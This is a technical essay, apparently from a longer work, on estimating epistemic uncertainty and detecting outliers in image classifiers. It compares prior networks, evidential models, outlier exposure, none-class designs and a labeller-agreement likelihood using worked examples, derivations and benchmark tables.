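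Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, dispense with the distribution over weights. Their prior network has one setting of the weights, but its output for each input is a whole distribution over possible predictions. They use a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two classes:

$$\operatorname{Dir}(\mu \mid \alpha) \;\propto\; \prod_{c=1}^{K} \mu_c^{\alpha_c - 1}, \qquad \alpha_c = e^{z_c}$$

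Here $\mu$ is a list of class probabilities and $z_c$ is the logit for class $c$. The averaged prediction for class $c$ is $\alpha_c$ divided by the sum of all the $\alpha$ values, which is the ordinary softmax. Adding 5 to every logit leaves this average unchanged but multiplies every $\alpha$ by about 148, making the distribution much sharper. Ordinary training has no effect on this sharpness, so a prior network can express epistemic uncertainty through it.

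The table compares two outputs for three classes. The uncertainties are in nats, which use the natural logarithm; one nat is 1.44 bits.

| Output | Averaged prediction | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) | One third each | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 |
| Dirichlet(100, 100, 100) | One third each | 1.099 | 1.095 | 0.003 |

Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) is flat, so every list of probabilities is equally plausible. Dirichlet(100, 100, 100) puts nearly all its weight close to equal probabilities. Malinin and Gales want the flat distribution for outliers and the sharp, central one for ordinary inputs whose classes overlap. Their training loss is the KL divergence from a target Dirichlet to the network's output. The target is flat for an outlier, while for an ordinary input it is sharp and favours the correct class.

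The exposure loss is the same for both rows because it depends only on the averaged prediction. The prior network's loss on an outlier is zero for the first row and 114 nats for the second, so this loss can target epistemic uncertainty specifically.

For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the best prior-network score had an AUROC of 0.985 on house numbers, compared with 0.908 for the entropy of an ordinary network. On two sets of photographs, the AUROC rose from 0.914 to 0.946 (LSUN) and from 0.887 to 0.946 (TinyImageNet). The prior network's classification error was slightly higher, at 8.5% compared with 8.0%. But the ordinary networks had not trained on outliers, so the gain in AUROC could come from training on outliers rather than from the Dirichlet output. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) complained that the experiments lacked controls. The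 prior network's plain entropy was also almost as good as its other scores.

The Dirichlet output made a larger difference when Malinin and Gales added strong noise to MNIST digits in both training and testing, with characters from other alphabets as outliers. The entropy of an ordinary network detected the outliers with an AUROC of only 0.584. The prior network reached 0.998 with differential entropy, which is highest when the Dirichlet is flat. With mutual information, the standard epistemic measure, its AUROC was 0.223, because ordinary digits usually had higher mutual information than the outliers.

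The loss may explain this reversal. Suppose the target for a labelled image is Dirichlet(98, 1, 1), with the 98 on its class, and noise makes three classes impossible to distinguish. The network has to fit one output to three conflicting targets, and the best fit is about Dirichlet(0.22, 0.22, 0.22). This distribution favours confident predictions but is split evenly over which class they pick. Its epistemic uncertainty is 0.66 nats, more than twice that of the flat target for outliers. Its differential entropy is lower than the flat target's, so differential entropy still correctly ranks outliers as more uncertain than these noisy images.

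### Ensembles rewarded for disagreeing

An ensemble can produce disagreement from separate networks instead. One way to train $M$ networks for this is to subtract their mutual information on outliers from the usual loss:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_m(y \mid x)\big] \;-\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[H\big[\bar p(y \mid x')\big] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big[p_m(y \mid x')\big]\Big]$$

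Here $\bar p$ is the average of the networks' predictions and $\gamma$ sets the size of the reward. When two networks classify a radio, the reward is greatest if one predicts "cat" with certainty and the other predicts "dog" with certainty. If both predict 50/50, they get no reward, even though that prediction minimizes the exposure loss. If Wang and Aitchison are right about radios, this objective trains every network to give a wrong answer. It also works poorly for the crayon cat, because half the networks would learn to call it a dog.

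Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles (DARE) encourage diversity without training on outliers. Each network is trained to make its weights as large as possible while still fitting the training data, in the hope that the networks' predictions will diverge elsewhere. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the software library of that name, compared DARE with an ordinary deep ensemble on CIFAR-10, using ten networks in each. The ordinary ensemble detected outliers better, with an AUROC of 0.901 against 0.879 for CIFAR-100 images and an average of 0.928 against 0.914 for four less similar datasets. Random initialization alone gave more useful disagreement than adding DARE's incentive did, though this comparison does not test an incentive applied directly to outliers.

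### More outliers of the same kind

We can test what all these methods report by adding more outliers of the same kind. Under a posterior, adding randomly labelled radios reduces epistemic uncertainty, as in the earlier Beta example. With three classes, observing 99 labels of each class updates Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) to Dirichlet(100, 100, 100). The two rows of the table above therefore describe the same model before and after it sees 297 labels, which reduce its epistemic uncertainty from 0.265 to 0.003 nats.

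By contrast, a prior network could output almost anything for a radio before it trains on radios. Each radio in the outlier set then pushes the output towards Dirichlet(1, 1, 1), and the target is still the same after a million radios. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020), which extends the method to numerical predictions, distinguishes prior networks from ensembles on the grounds that the loss function and training data specify how a prior network's distribution behaves.

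The comparison is not quite fair, because a prior network's outliers have no labels, and unlabelled inputs leave a posterior unchanged. A Bayesian model with a flat prior for radios would also stay at 0.265 nats. The two models differ once outliers are labelled. If someone labels some crayon cats and moves them from the outlier set to the training set, the prior network's target for them switches from a flat Dirichlet to a sharp one. The modeller chooses how sharp it is, and that choice is the same for one drawing as for a thousand, whereas a posterior would sharpen gradually as labels accumulated.

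LULA's uncertainty responds partly to labels. Once labelled images activate one of its hidden units, a new Laplace approximation gives that unit's outgoing weight a smaller variance. But if similar images remain in the outlier set, further training rewards units that restore the variance. The ensemble objective also keeps rewarding disagreement on radios, however many of them the networks have been trained on.

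Hofman and colleagues show the expected response to labels in a different kind of model, a random forest of ten decision trees. The forest learned from synthetic loan applications one at a time. After 2,000 applications, the applicants changed abruptly from older people with high salaries to younger people with lower salaries, while the rule for approving loans stayed the same. Epistemic uncertainty rose briefly and then fell as the forest learned from the new applicants, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed high. When the shift was gradual, epistemic uncertainty hardly changed.

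### Why critics reject the epistemic reading

In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue that a network cannot be trained on labels to report its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Labels are samples from the true class probabilities, so they can be used to check predicted probabilities. No comparable samples exist for epistemic uncertainty, because it depends on the learner's assumptions and prior knowledge as well as the data.

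Their main target is a loss used in evidential deep learning, a family of methods in which a network outputs a Dirichlet distribution and its sharpness represents the amount of evidence. For an output distribution $Q$ and an observed label $y$, the loss averages the ordinary loss over $Q$. Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim Q}\big[-\log \mu_y\big] \;\ge\; -\log \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim Q}\big[\mu_y\big]$$

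The right-hand side is the loss of a distribution with all its weight on the average prediction, so spreading out $Q$ can only increase the loss. Suppose a coin has come up heads once and tails once. With a flat prior, the correct posterior for the probability of heads is Beta(2, 2), which has an average loss of 0.833 nats per toss. Complete certainty that the probability is 50% has a loss of 0.693. Training therefore favours complete certainty whether the coin has been tossed twice or two million times.

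Evidential methods usually add a penalty for departing from a flat distribution. Bengs and colleagues note that the right penalty recovers Bayesian inference: if one adds up the log losses of all the observations and adds the KL divergence from $Q$ to the prior once, the minimum is the posterior. But if one averages the losses and gives the KL term a fixed weight $\lambda$, the result for the coin is

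$$\text{Beta}\left(1 + \frac{f}{\lambda},\; 1 + \frac{1-f}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $f$ is the fraction of heads. The number of tosses has dropped out. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and equal numbers of heads and tails, the answer is Beta(6, 6) after two tosses or two million. The modeller's choice of $\lambda$ determines the reported epistemic uncertainty, and more evidence doesn't reduce it.

This argument does not apply directly to prior networks, because their loss compares the output with a chosen target and so does not favour complete certainty. But Bengs and colleagues also warn that a loss can impose epistemic uncertainty on a learner, which would then report it only because doing so lowers the loss. The flat target for outliers fits this description well.

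### Using the number only as a score

One can reply that an outlier detector only has to rank inputs correctly, so its score needs no Bayesian interpretation. Malinin and Gales partly take this position. They separate uncertainty about the weights from "distributional uncertainty", which comes from a mismatch between training and test data, and they use a single estimate of the weights. The NeurIPS reviewer correctly objected that the paper therefore contains no model uncertainty, but that is no reason to reject the score if it detects outliers.

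The reply is sound for detection, but it gives up the main reason for preferring epistemic uncertainty to any other score. A prior network then needs to be compared with ordinary outlier exposure on the same outliers, which the 2018 image experiments did not do. Malinin and Gales also suggest using distributional uncertainty to decide which data to collect, but a prior network with radios in its outlier set would keep selecting radios no matter how many had already been collected.

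### Evidential models in a large comparison

Hofman and colleagues tested 23 uncertainty methods for outlier detection, including several evidential ones. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 and used two outlier datasets close to ImageNet's classes (SSB-hard and NINCO) and two less similar ones (iNaturalist and Textures). For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and used CIFAR-100 as the similar outliers. They scored each method with the epistemic measure from its original paper and averaged the AUROC over three runs.

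| Method | ImageNet, similar | ImageNet, less similar | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-10, less similar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Evidential deep learning (EDL) | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior network | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |
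| Natural posterior network | not reported | not reported | 0.256 | 0.220 |

The credal wrapper uses the same ten networks as the deep ensemble, but takes the lowest and highest probabilities they give each class. Every evidential model did worse than the ordinary network. The posterior network was close to chance on ImageNet, and the natural posterior network, a later variant, gave most outliers a lower outlier score than ordinary images. EDL was sometimes near the bottom, but on CIFAR-10 it beat a variational Bayesian network, which scored 0.828 and 0.835.

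Some of these results may reflect poor training or unsuitable settings. Hofman and colleagues mostly used the original papers' settings, and the posterior network was also among the weakest on ImageNet when allowed to decline its most uncertain cases. In active learning on CIFAR-10, EDL's average accuracy was 0.622, compared with 0.794 for an ordinary network trained on randomly chosen images. That gap could come from a weak classifier as well as a poor choice of images.

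The comparison supports the critics of evidential learning but provides little evidence about training on outliers, because EDL and the posterior network learn only from labelled training images. EDL penalises sharp Dirichlet distributions, while the posterior network estimates how densely the training images of each class fill its feature space and assigns high uncertainty where they are sparse. The probly library includes prior networks, which train on outliers, but the published results don't include them.

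## Which labels could outliers be given so that Bayes' rule applies?

A network can learn from an outlier, such as a radio, by Bayes' rule only if it has a label for it or some other observation whose probability depends on the weights. In *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, Kristiadi and colleagues propose four ways to supply one, ordered from the most principled to the most heuristic. The first adds a class for outliers. The rest keep the original classes and choose labels that favour uniform predictions.

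### A class for everything else

The simplest option is to add an output to the network for "none of the above" and label every outlier with it. With $K$ ordinary classes, the likelihood of an outlier $x'$ is

$$p(y = K+1 \mid x', \theta) = \frac{e^{z_{K+1}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K+1} e^{z_j}}$$

This is the usual likelihood for a classifier, so Bayes' rule applies without further changes. It assumes that "none" is a correct label for every outlier. That seems fair for the radio, since a person allowed to answer "neither" would do so. Unlike a 50/50 label for the radio, which would be invented, "none" also records a fact, because whoever assembles the training set knows which images came from the outlier collection.

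Suppose a network's logits for an image of a radio are 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 6 for "none". The probabilities are 4.7%, 0.6% and 94.7%. If both animal logits were 2.43 instead, the probability of "none" would be the same, and so would the likelihood. The "none" label therefore provides no evidence about whether cat or dog should be more probable for a radio.

### Labels that are themselves probabilities

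Another option is to let labels be lists of probabilities, or soft labels. An outlier gets the uniform label $u = (1/K, \dots, 1/K)$, and a cat photograph gets $(1, 0)$, a one-hot label. The likelihood then has to be a distribution over soft labels, and Kristiadi and colleagues use the Dirichlet distribution. They centre it on the network's prediction $p(x)$:

$$\log p(y \mid x, \theta) = \log\Gamma(\gamma) - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\Gamma\big(\gamma p_k(x)\big) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\gamma p_k(x) - 1\big)\log y_k$$

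Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, and the modeller chooses $\gamma$, which sets how closely labels are expected to cluster around the prediction. For the label $u$, the likelihood is highest when the prediction is uniform. With $\gamma = 10$, a network that predicts 50/50 for the radio has about 4,800 times the likelihood of one that predicts 99/1. With $\gamma = 2$, the ratio is 49.

If the network could set $\gamma$, the likelihood of the outlier labels could grow without limit. *The continuous categorical* (Gordon-Rodriguez, Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham, 2020) points out that this can happen when a Dirichlet is fitted to a single soft label and concentrates on it. Adding more outliers would not prevent this, because they all have the same label here.

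Fixing $\gamma$ avoids the problem, but the model then describes the labels poorly. With $\gamma = 10$ and a prediction of 50/50, the model implies that soft labels vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. But the modeller sets every outlier label to exactly 50%.

One-hot labels cause a more serious failure. For the label $(1, 0)$, the formula contains $(\gamma p_{\text{dog}} - 1)\log 0$, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. With $\gamma = 10$, the likelihood is infinite for every network that gives "dog" less than 10% and zero for every network that gives it more. The likelihood is therefore the same for a network that gives "cat" 91% as for one that gives it 99%. At exactly 10%, the term is zero times infinity, which is undefined.

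Label smoothing, which moves each one-hot label slightly towards uniform, removes the zeros but leaves a bias. Suppose 80% of a certain kind of blurred photograph show cats, and we smooth the labels to 99.5% and 0.5%. With $\gamma = 10$, the best-fitting prediction under the Dirichlet likelihood is 92% cat, while under the ordinary likelihood it is almost exactly 80%. Gordon-Rodriguez and colleagues trace this bias to the fact that the Dirichlet uses the average logarithm of the labels instead of the average label. Kristiadi and colleagues found that networks trained with the Dirichlet likelihood throughout generalised worse.

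They therefore also propose mixed labels. Ordinary images keep their usual labels and likelihood, and only outliers get soft labels:

$$\log p(\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}, \mathcal{D}_{\text{out}} \mid \theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}(x_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \operatorname{Dir}\big(u \mid \gamma\, p(x'_i)\big)$$

This avoids the zeros because every entry of $u$ is positive. It assumes that one process labels photographs by picking a class and another labels outliers by assigning probabilities. Kristiadi and colleagues compare this to training one network on two tasks. The comparison makes the formula coherent, but no real process assigns probabilities to outliers such as radios.

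### Every label at once

The last construction gives the exposure loss itself a likelihood. Kristiadi and colleagues enter each outlier in the dataset $K$ times, once under every ordinary label, so the radio appears as a cat and again as a dog. The ordinary likelihood of these entries is

$$\log p(\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}} \mid \theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x'_i)$$

The published version of this equation has a minus sign on the left but none on the right, and the two sides must have the same sign. With the sign corrected, the sum is the exposure term multiplied by a negative constant, so maximising this likelihood is the same as minimising the exposure loss on outliers.

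The constant matters for a posterior, however. The exposure loss averages over the $K$ labels, while the log-likelihood sums over them, so one outlier counts as $K$ observations. An image of a radio would count as two labelled examples in a cat-and-dog classifier and as a thousand in an ImageNet classifier, even though we know no more about the image in the second case.

Recovering the original loss requires raising the likelihood to a power below one, a form of tempering. Kristiadi and colleagues give the power as $1/(KM)$ for $M$ outliers. If the log-likelihood of the photographs is still a sum, this power makes the whole outlier set count as one observation.

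The objective that Hendrycks and colleagues used gives the outliers yet another total weight. It averages the loss over photographs and over outliers separately, so multiplying it by the number of photographs $N$ turns the first term into an ordinary log-likelihood and gives the outliers a total weight of $\lambda N$. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs and $\lambda = 0.5$, the outliers count as 25,000 observations, however many there are. Entering 300,000 outliers under all ten labels would instead add three million observations.

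Wang and Aitchison are therefore right that the exposure loss as written is not a log-likelihood. Kristiadi and colleagues' version is a log-likelihood, but for a dataset with invented labels, and it provides a different amount of evidence.

One could instead treat the loss as the likelihood of a single soft label $u$, since the cross-entropy for a soft label $y$ is the negative log of $\prod_k p_k^{y_k}$. Gordon-Rodriguez, Pleiss and colleagues (2020), in *Uses and Abuses of the Cross-Entropy Loss*, explain that this product is not a probability distribution over soft labels, because it does not integrate to one. With two classes, the integral is 0.50 for a prediction of 50/50 and 0.21 for 99/1. Dividing the product by its integral gives the continuous categorical distribution. Under this distribution, the evidence from a radio for the 50/50 network over the 99/1 network falls from a ratio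 of 5.0 to 2.1.

The continuous categorical also works with one-hot labels, so it could replace the Dirichlet. But the formula for its normalising constant is numerically unstable near uniform predictions, which outlier exposure encourages. Gordon-Rodriguez and colleagues blame this instability for poor results when they trained a network to imitate an expert at the video game Pong. In image classification with smoothed labels, correcting the loss with this constant raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points in some networks and not at all in others. *Robust Classification by Coupling Data Mollification with Label Smoothing* (2024) derives a similar correction and reports no improvement from it.

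### One random label per outlier

The exposure loss has a simpler interpretation if each outlier gets one label $\tilde y$, drawn uniformly from the $K$ classes. The ordinary likelihood applies, and each outlier counts as one observation. The average log-likelihood over the possible labels is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y}\big[\log p_{\tilde y}(x')\big] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')$$

This equals the negative of the exposure loss without tempering. It also fits the claim that people would choose at random if asked to label a radio as a cat or a dog.

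The expectation has to be of the log-likelihood. If we know that somebody drew a label at random but not which one, Bayes' rule averages the likelihood instead. That average is $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k(x') = \frac{1}{K}$ for every network, so the radio is as uninformative as it was with no label. The exposure loss is therefore evidence only if we treat the random labels as observed.

If we draw a random label for each outlier instead of averaging over the possible labels, the result depends on which labels we draw. Many similar radios would receive balanced labels, so a network would learn to predict 50/50. But a large network can memorise each image's label and become confident about the radios it has seen.

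Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise*, avoid memorisation by drawing new labels in every epoch. They show that the expected gradient from an outlier then equals the gradient of the exposure loss. They mainly wanted to train on mislabelled photographs, and they tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise. It achieved an average AUROC of 0.967 for detecting outliers and an accuracy of 86.3%, compared with 0.942 and 78.1% for the exposure loss. They attribute the difference to the randomness of the individual gradients, which makes it harder for the network to fit the wrong labels.

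Redrawing the outliers' labels every epoch works for a single network, but in a posterior each draw would count as a new observation, so training for 200 epochs would count each outlier 200 times. A Bayesian version has to draw the labels once and keep them, or use the average log-likelihood.

### How much one radio changes the posterior

In the earlier example, half the posterior is on a network that predicts 50/50 for a radio, and a quarter is on each of two networks that predict 99/1 and 1/99. The table shows the effect of adding a single radio to the data. The ratio compares the likelihood of the 50/50 network with that of a confident one.

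| How the radio enters | Likelihood ratio | Share of the 50/50 network | Epistemic uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 1 | 50% | 0.46 bits |
| One random label | 0.5 or 50 | 50% | 0.29 bits |
| Uniform label, continuous categorical | 2.1 | 68% | 0.29 bits |
| Average over random labels (exposure loss) | 5.0 | 83% | 0.15 bits |
| Once under each label | 25 | 96% | 0.04 bits |
| Uniform label, Dirichlet with $\gamma = 10$ | 4,800 | over 99.9% | under 0.001 bits |

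With one random label, the ratio is 0.5 for the confident network that agrees with the label and 50 for the other confident network. The posterior moves towards one animal, and total uncertainty drops from 1 to 0.83 bits. Balancing this out takes more labels. In the remaining rows, total uncertainty stays at 1 bit, and conditioning on the radio turns epistemic uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty.

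All the uniform-label methods favour the same prediction, but the strength of the evidence varies by a factor of about two thousand between them. None of them gives a reason to prefer one strength over another.

### What outlier exposure estimates

We can also work out what the exposure loss would produce with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit it. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of ordinary images and training outliers at $x$, and let $p(k \mid x)$ be the true class probabilities for ordinary images there. If the network predicts $q_k$ at $x$, its expected loss at that point is

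$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \log q_k, \qquad w_k = p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(k \mid x) + \frac{\lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{K}$$

The probabilities $q_k$ must sum to one. At the minimum, the ratio $w_k / q_k$ therefore has to be the same for every class, since otherwise moving a little probability from one class to another would lower the loss. So $q_k$ is proportional to $w_k$, and dividing by the sum of the weights gives

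$$q_k = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(k \mid x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove this result in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Suppose there are ten classes, $\lambda = 1$, the two densities are equal at $x$, and an ordinary image at $x$ would certainly be a cat. The network should then give "cat" a probability of $(1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55$ and each of the other nine classes 0.05.

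This makes $\lambda$ the assumed ratio of outliers to ordinary images, rather than just a tuning parameter. With $\lambda = 0.5$, or one outlier for every two ordinary images, the probability of "cat" rises to 0.70. If each outlier is entered under all ten labels without rescaling, equal numbers of outliers and ordinary images have the same effect as $\lambda = 10$, and the probability of "cat" falls to 0.18.

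We can write the solution more simply using the probability that an image at $x$ is an ordinary one:

$$\pi(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}, \qquad q_k = \pi(x)\,p(k \mid x) + \frac{1 - \pi(x)}{K}$$

Outlier exposure thus estimates a mixture of the correct class probabilities and a uniform distribution. But $\pi(x)$ is undefined where both densities are zero. A new kind of outlier may lie in such a region, and the prediction there depends on how the network generalises.

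### One output or two

Trained on the same data, a network with a "none" class should learn to give "none" a probability of $1 - \pi(x)$ and each ordinary class a probability of $\pi(x)\,p(k \mid x)$. Spreading the probability of "none" evenly over the ordinary classes gives the prediction from outlier exposure. This step cannot be reversed, because outlier exposure merges doubt about whether the input is an outlier with doubt about which class it belongs to. The table shows the ideal predictions with ten classes and $\lambda = 1$.

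| Image | None class: "none" | None class: highest ordinary class | Outlier exposure: highest class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear cat, found only among photographs | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear cat, equally common in both sets | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Photograph that fits all ten classes equally | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Image found only among outliers | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The last two rows have the same prediction under outlier exposure. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin differs by country and the other is the same everywhere, so photographs of the common side are ordinary images with an unpredictable label. If the training outliers are poker chips, outlier exposure produces a uniform prediction for both the common side and the chips. No score computed from that prediction can separate the two, but a model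 with a none class can separate them easily.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also consider a separate classifier for whether an image is an outlier. Their network has $K$ outputs for the classes and one for this decision, and the two tasks share all the earlier layers. In this design, the likelihood of a cat photograph is the probability of being ordinary times the probability of "cat" among ordinary images. The none-class likelihood factors in the same way:

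$$p(y = k \mid x, \theta) = \big(1 - p_{\text{none}}(x)\big)\; p(y = k \mid x, \text{not none}, \theta)$$

The two designs therefore use the same observations and have the same ideal solution. They differ in how the weights produce the probabilities, and the separate classifier can also learn from unlabelled ordinary images.

In practice, these differences mattered little. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained all the methods on the same outliers, a large collection of web photographs, and tested them on several other kinds of outliers. FPR95 in the table is the percentage of outliers that the detector accepts.

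| Method and score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outlier exposure, highest class probability | 15.2 | 35.0 |
| None class, probability of "none" | 18.8 | 31.1 |
| None class, highest ordinary class probability | 16.5 | 33.3 |
| Separate classifier, combined with highest class probability | 16.0 | 33.0 |

No method was consistently best, and the averages for these four over five combinations of datasets ranged only from 18.4 to 19.6. The choice of score had a larger effect on particular outliers. For a CIFAR-10 network with a none class, scoring images by the probability of "none" missed only 2% of house numbers but 72% of CIFAR-100 images. Scoring them by the highest ordinary class probability missed 8% and 55%. This second score reflects how well an image fits one of the classes, so it depends less on which outliers were in the training set. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend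 it as the safest choice for unknown situations.

Sharing layers between the two classifiers mattered more. Training them as separate networks and combining the results raised FPR95 from 16.1 to 21.4 on CIFAR-10 and from 33.1 to 41.9 on CIFAR-100.

### Where a none class puts the doubt

Uniform labels and the exposure loss turn epistemic uncertainty on outliers into aleatoric uncertainty. With a none class, training on labelled radios instead makes the networks agree on "none", so the entropy over all $K+1$ outputs becomes low. A detector that used this entropy would rank a familiar radio among the images least likely to be outliers, so the outlier score has to come from the probability of "none" or from the ordinary classes.

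The networks can still disagree about the ordinary classes. Suppose the three networks in the example all give a radio a 95% probability of "none" and divide the other 5% as before, at 50/50, 99/1 and 1/99. Conditional on the radio not being "none", epistemic uncertainty is still 0.46 bits, but this adds only 5% as much, or 0.02 bits, to the uncertainty of the full prediction. Gradient descent may still flatten the ordinary probabilities a little, because it lowers the largest ordinary-class logit fastest, but the likelihood doesn't require it.

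This freedom is useful for the crayon cat. If the outlier set contains drawings, every construction gives them a wrong label. In *Be Bayesian by Attachments to Catch More Uncertainty*, Shen, Pan and colleagues (2023) similarly object to uniform labels. They argue that a network trained on handwritten digits, for example, should be less uncertain about a printed digit than about a picture of an animal, and that labels so different from the true ones make the posterior questionable.

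The same objection applies to a none class, since "none" is the wrong label for a printed digit. But unlike a uniform label, a none class does not penalise a network for ranking the correct digit above the other nine. The correct class still loses probability to "none", and Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that this is why their none-class networks were less well calibrated on corrupted photographs, which resemble outliers but keep their original labels.

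## How does a model of human labelling give outliers a likelihood?

The uniform and random labels in the previous section were made up, since nobody observes that a radio is half cat and half dog. Wang and Aitchison instead model an event that could actually happen, in which several people try to label a picture of a radio as a cat or a dog and disagree. The probability of disagreement depends on the class probabilities, so we can use Bayes' rule to treat disagreement as evidence about the weights.

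### Agreement among labellers

Aitchison (2020) developed the underlying model in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks* to explain why artificially sharpening the posterior usually improves the predictions of Bayesian image classifiers. Raising the likelihood to a power above one gives a tempered posterior, and raising the prior to that power as well gives a cold posterior. If the prior and likelihood were right, sharpening should only make predictions worse. Aitchison suspected that the likelihood was wrong, because it ignores how people select the images in a dataset.

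In Aitchison's simplified account, someone draws an image from a broad collection and shows it to $S$ people. Each person must independently choose one of the $K$ classes, and picks at random if the image is ambiguous. If all $S$ people agree, the image enters the dataset with that label. Otherwise, its label is undefined. Wang and Aitchison apply this to outliers that fit no class, such as the radio, where every labeller has to guess.

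Let $p_k(x)$ be the network's softmax probability for class $k$, now interpreted as the probability that a single labeller picks it. The labellers choose independently, so the probability that they all pick class $k$ is a product of $S$ equal factors. Disagreement takes up whatever probability is left:

$$P(y = k \mid x, \theta) = p_k(x)^S, \qquad P(\text{undefined} \mid x, \theta) = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x)^S$$

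If each of ten labellers has a 95% chance of calling a photograph a cat, they all do so with a probability of 60%.

The probability of an undefined label is zero when the network is certain, because one $p_k$ is then 1. It is highest when all classes are equally probable. For $S > 1$ the function $p^S$ is convex, and the $p_k$ average $1/K$, so the average of the $p_k^S$ is at least $(1/K)^S$. The sum $\sum_k p_k^S$ is therefore at least $K^{1-S}$, with equality only when every $p_k$ is $1/K$.

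With one labeller ($S = 1$), there can be no disagreement, so an undefined label is impossible. With two labellers and two classes, the probability of an undefined label is $2\,p_{\text{cat}}\,p_{\text{dog}}$. This is proportional to the likelihood that Kristiadi and colleagues obtained by entering the radio once under each label. In this one case, their invented dataset describes a possible event, in which one person labels the radio "cat" and the other labels it "dog".

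An unlabelled image of a radio left the posterior unchanged because the probabilities of its possible labels add up to one for every network. The posterior also stays unchanged under this model if we know nothing about the labelling. But we can now learn whether people agreed about an image without learning which labels they gave, and this distinguishes between networks.

### Which networks an undefined label rules out

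The table shows the probability of an undefined label for two classes and ten labellers. The last two columns show how strongly one radio supports a 50/50 network over the network in that row. For the exposure loss, the radio counts as one observation.

| Higher class probability | P(undefined) | Ratio, undefined label | Ratio, exposure loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.972 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
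| 0.9 | 0.651 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.096 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 0.999 | 0.010 | 100 | 16 |

The undefined label is strong evidence against very confident networks, but it barely distinguishes a network that predicts 50/50 from one that predicts 70/30. Even if each labeller has a 70% chance of saying "cat", ten of them will almost never be unanimous. Compared with the undefined label's likelihood, the exposure loss penalises moderate preferences more and extreme confidence less.

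With ten classes the difference is greater. A network that splits all its probability between cat and dog still gives an undefined label a probability of 0.998, whereas the exposure loss grows without limit as the probabilities of the other eight classes approach zero. To make an undefined label likely, the network must therefore be unsure of the class, but it doesn't have to give all classes equal probability.

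*AOE* argues that uniform targets soften predictions too much, and proves that training towards them shrinks the gaps between logits. With two classes, the gradient of the exposure loss with respect to the gap is 0.10 when the prediction is 60/40 and 0.49 when it is 99/1. For the undefined label with ten labellers, the gradient is 0.02 at 60/40 and 0.95 at 99/1. Training on undefined labels therefore also shrinks the gaps, but it has little effect on predictions that are already uncertain.

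Increasing the number of labellers, $S$, weakens the evidence from an outlier and strengthens the evidence from each labelled photograph. With two labellers, a single radio favours 50/50 over 99/1 by a factor of 25. With fifty, the factor is only 2.5, because fifty people will often include a dissenter even if each has a 99% chance of saying "cat".

### How much disagreement remains

Raina (2025), in *Logit Disagreement*, points out that an observation leaves the posterior unchanged if every network gives it the same probability. Suppose the posterior is split evenly between a network that predicts 70/30 for radios and one that predicts 30/70. Both give an undefined label a probability of 0.972, so no number of radios labelled undefined will change this split. Epistemic uncertainty stays at 0.12 bits because the undefined label is evidence about how confident a network should be, not about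 which class it should favour.

If the posterior also contains networks closer to 50/50, their posterior probability slowly rises. The next table starts from the Beta(1, 1) distribution used earlier, in which the networks' probabilities of "cat" are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It shows the epistemic uncertainty, in bits, after different numbers of similar radios.

| Radios observed | Exposure loss | Undefined label, $S = 10$ |
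| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.279 | 0.279 |
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.199 |
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.085 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.022 |

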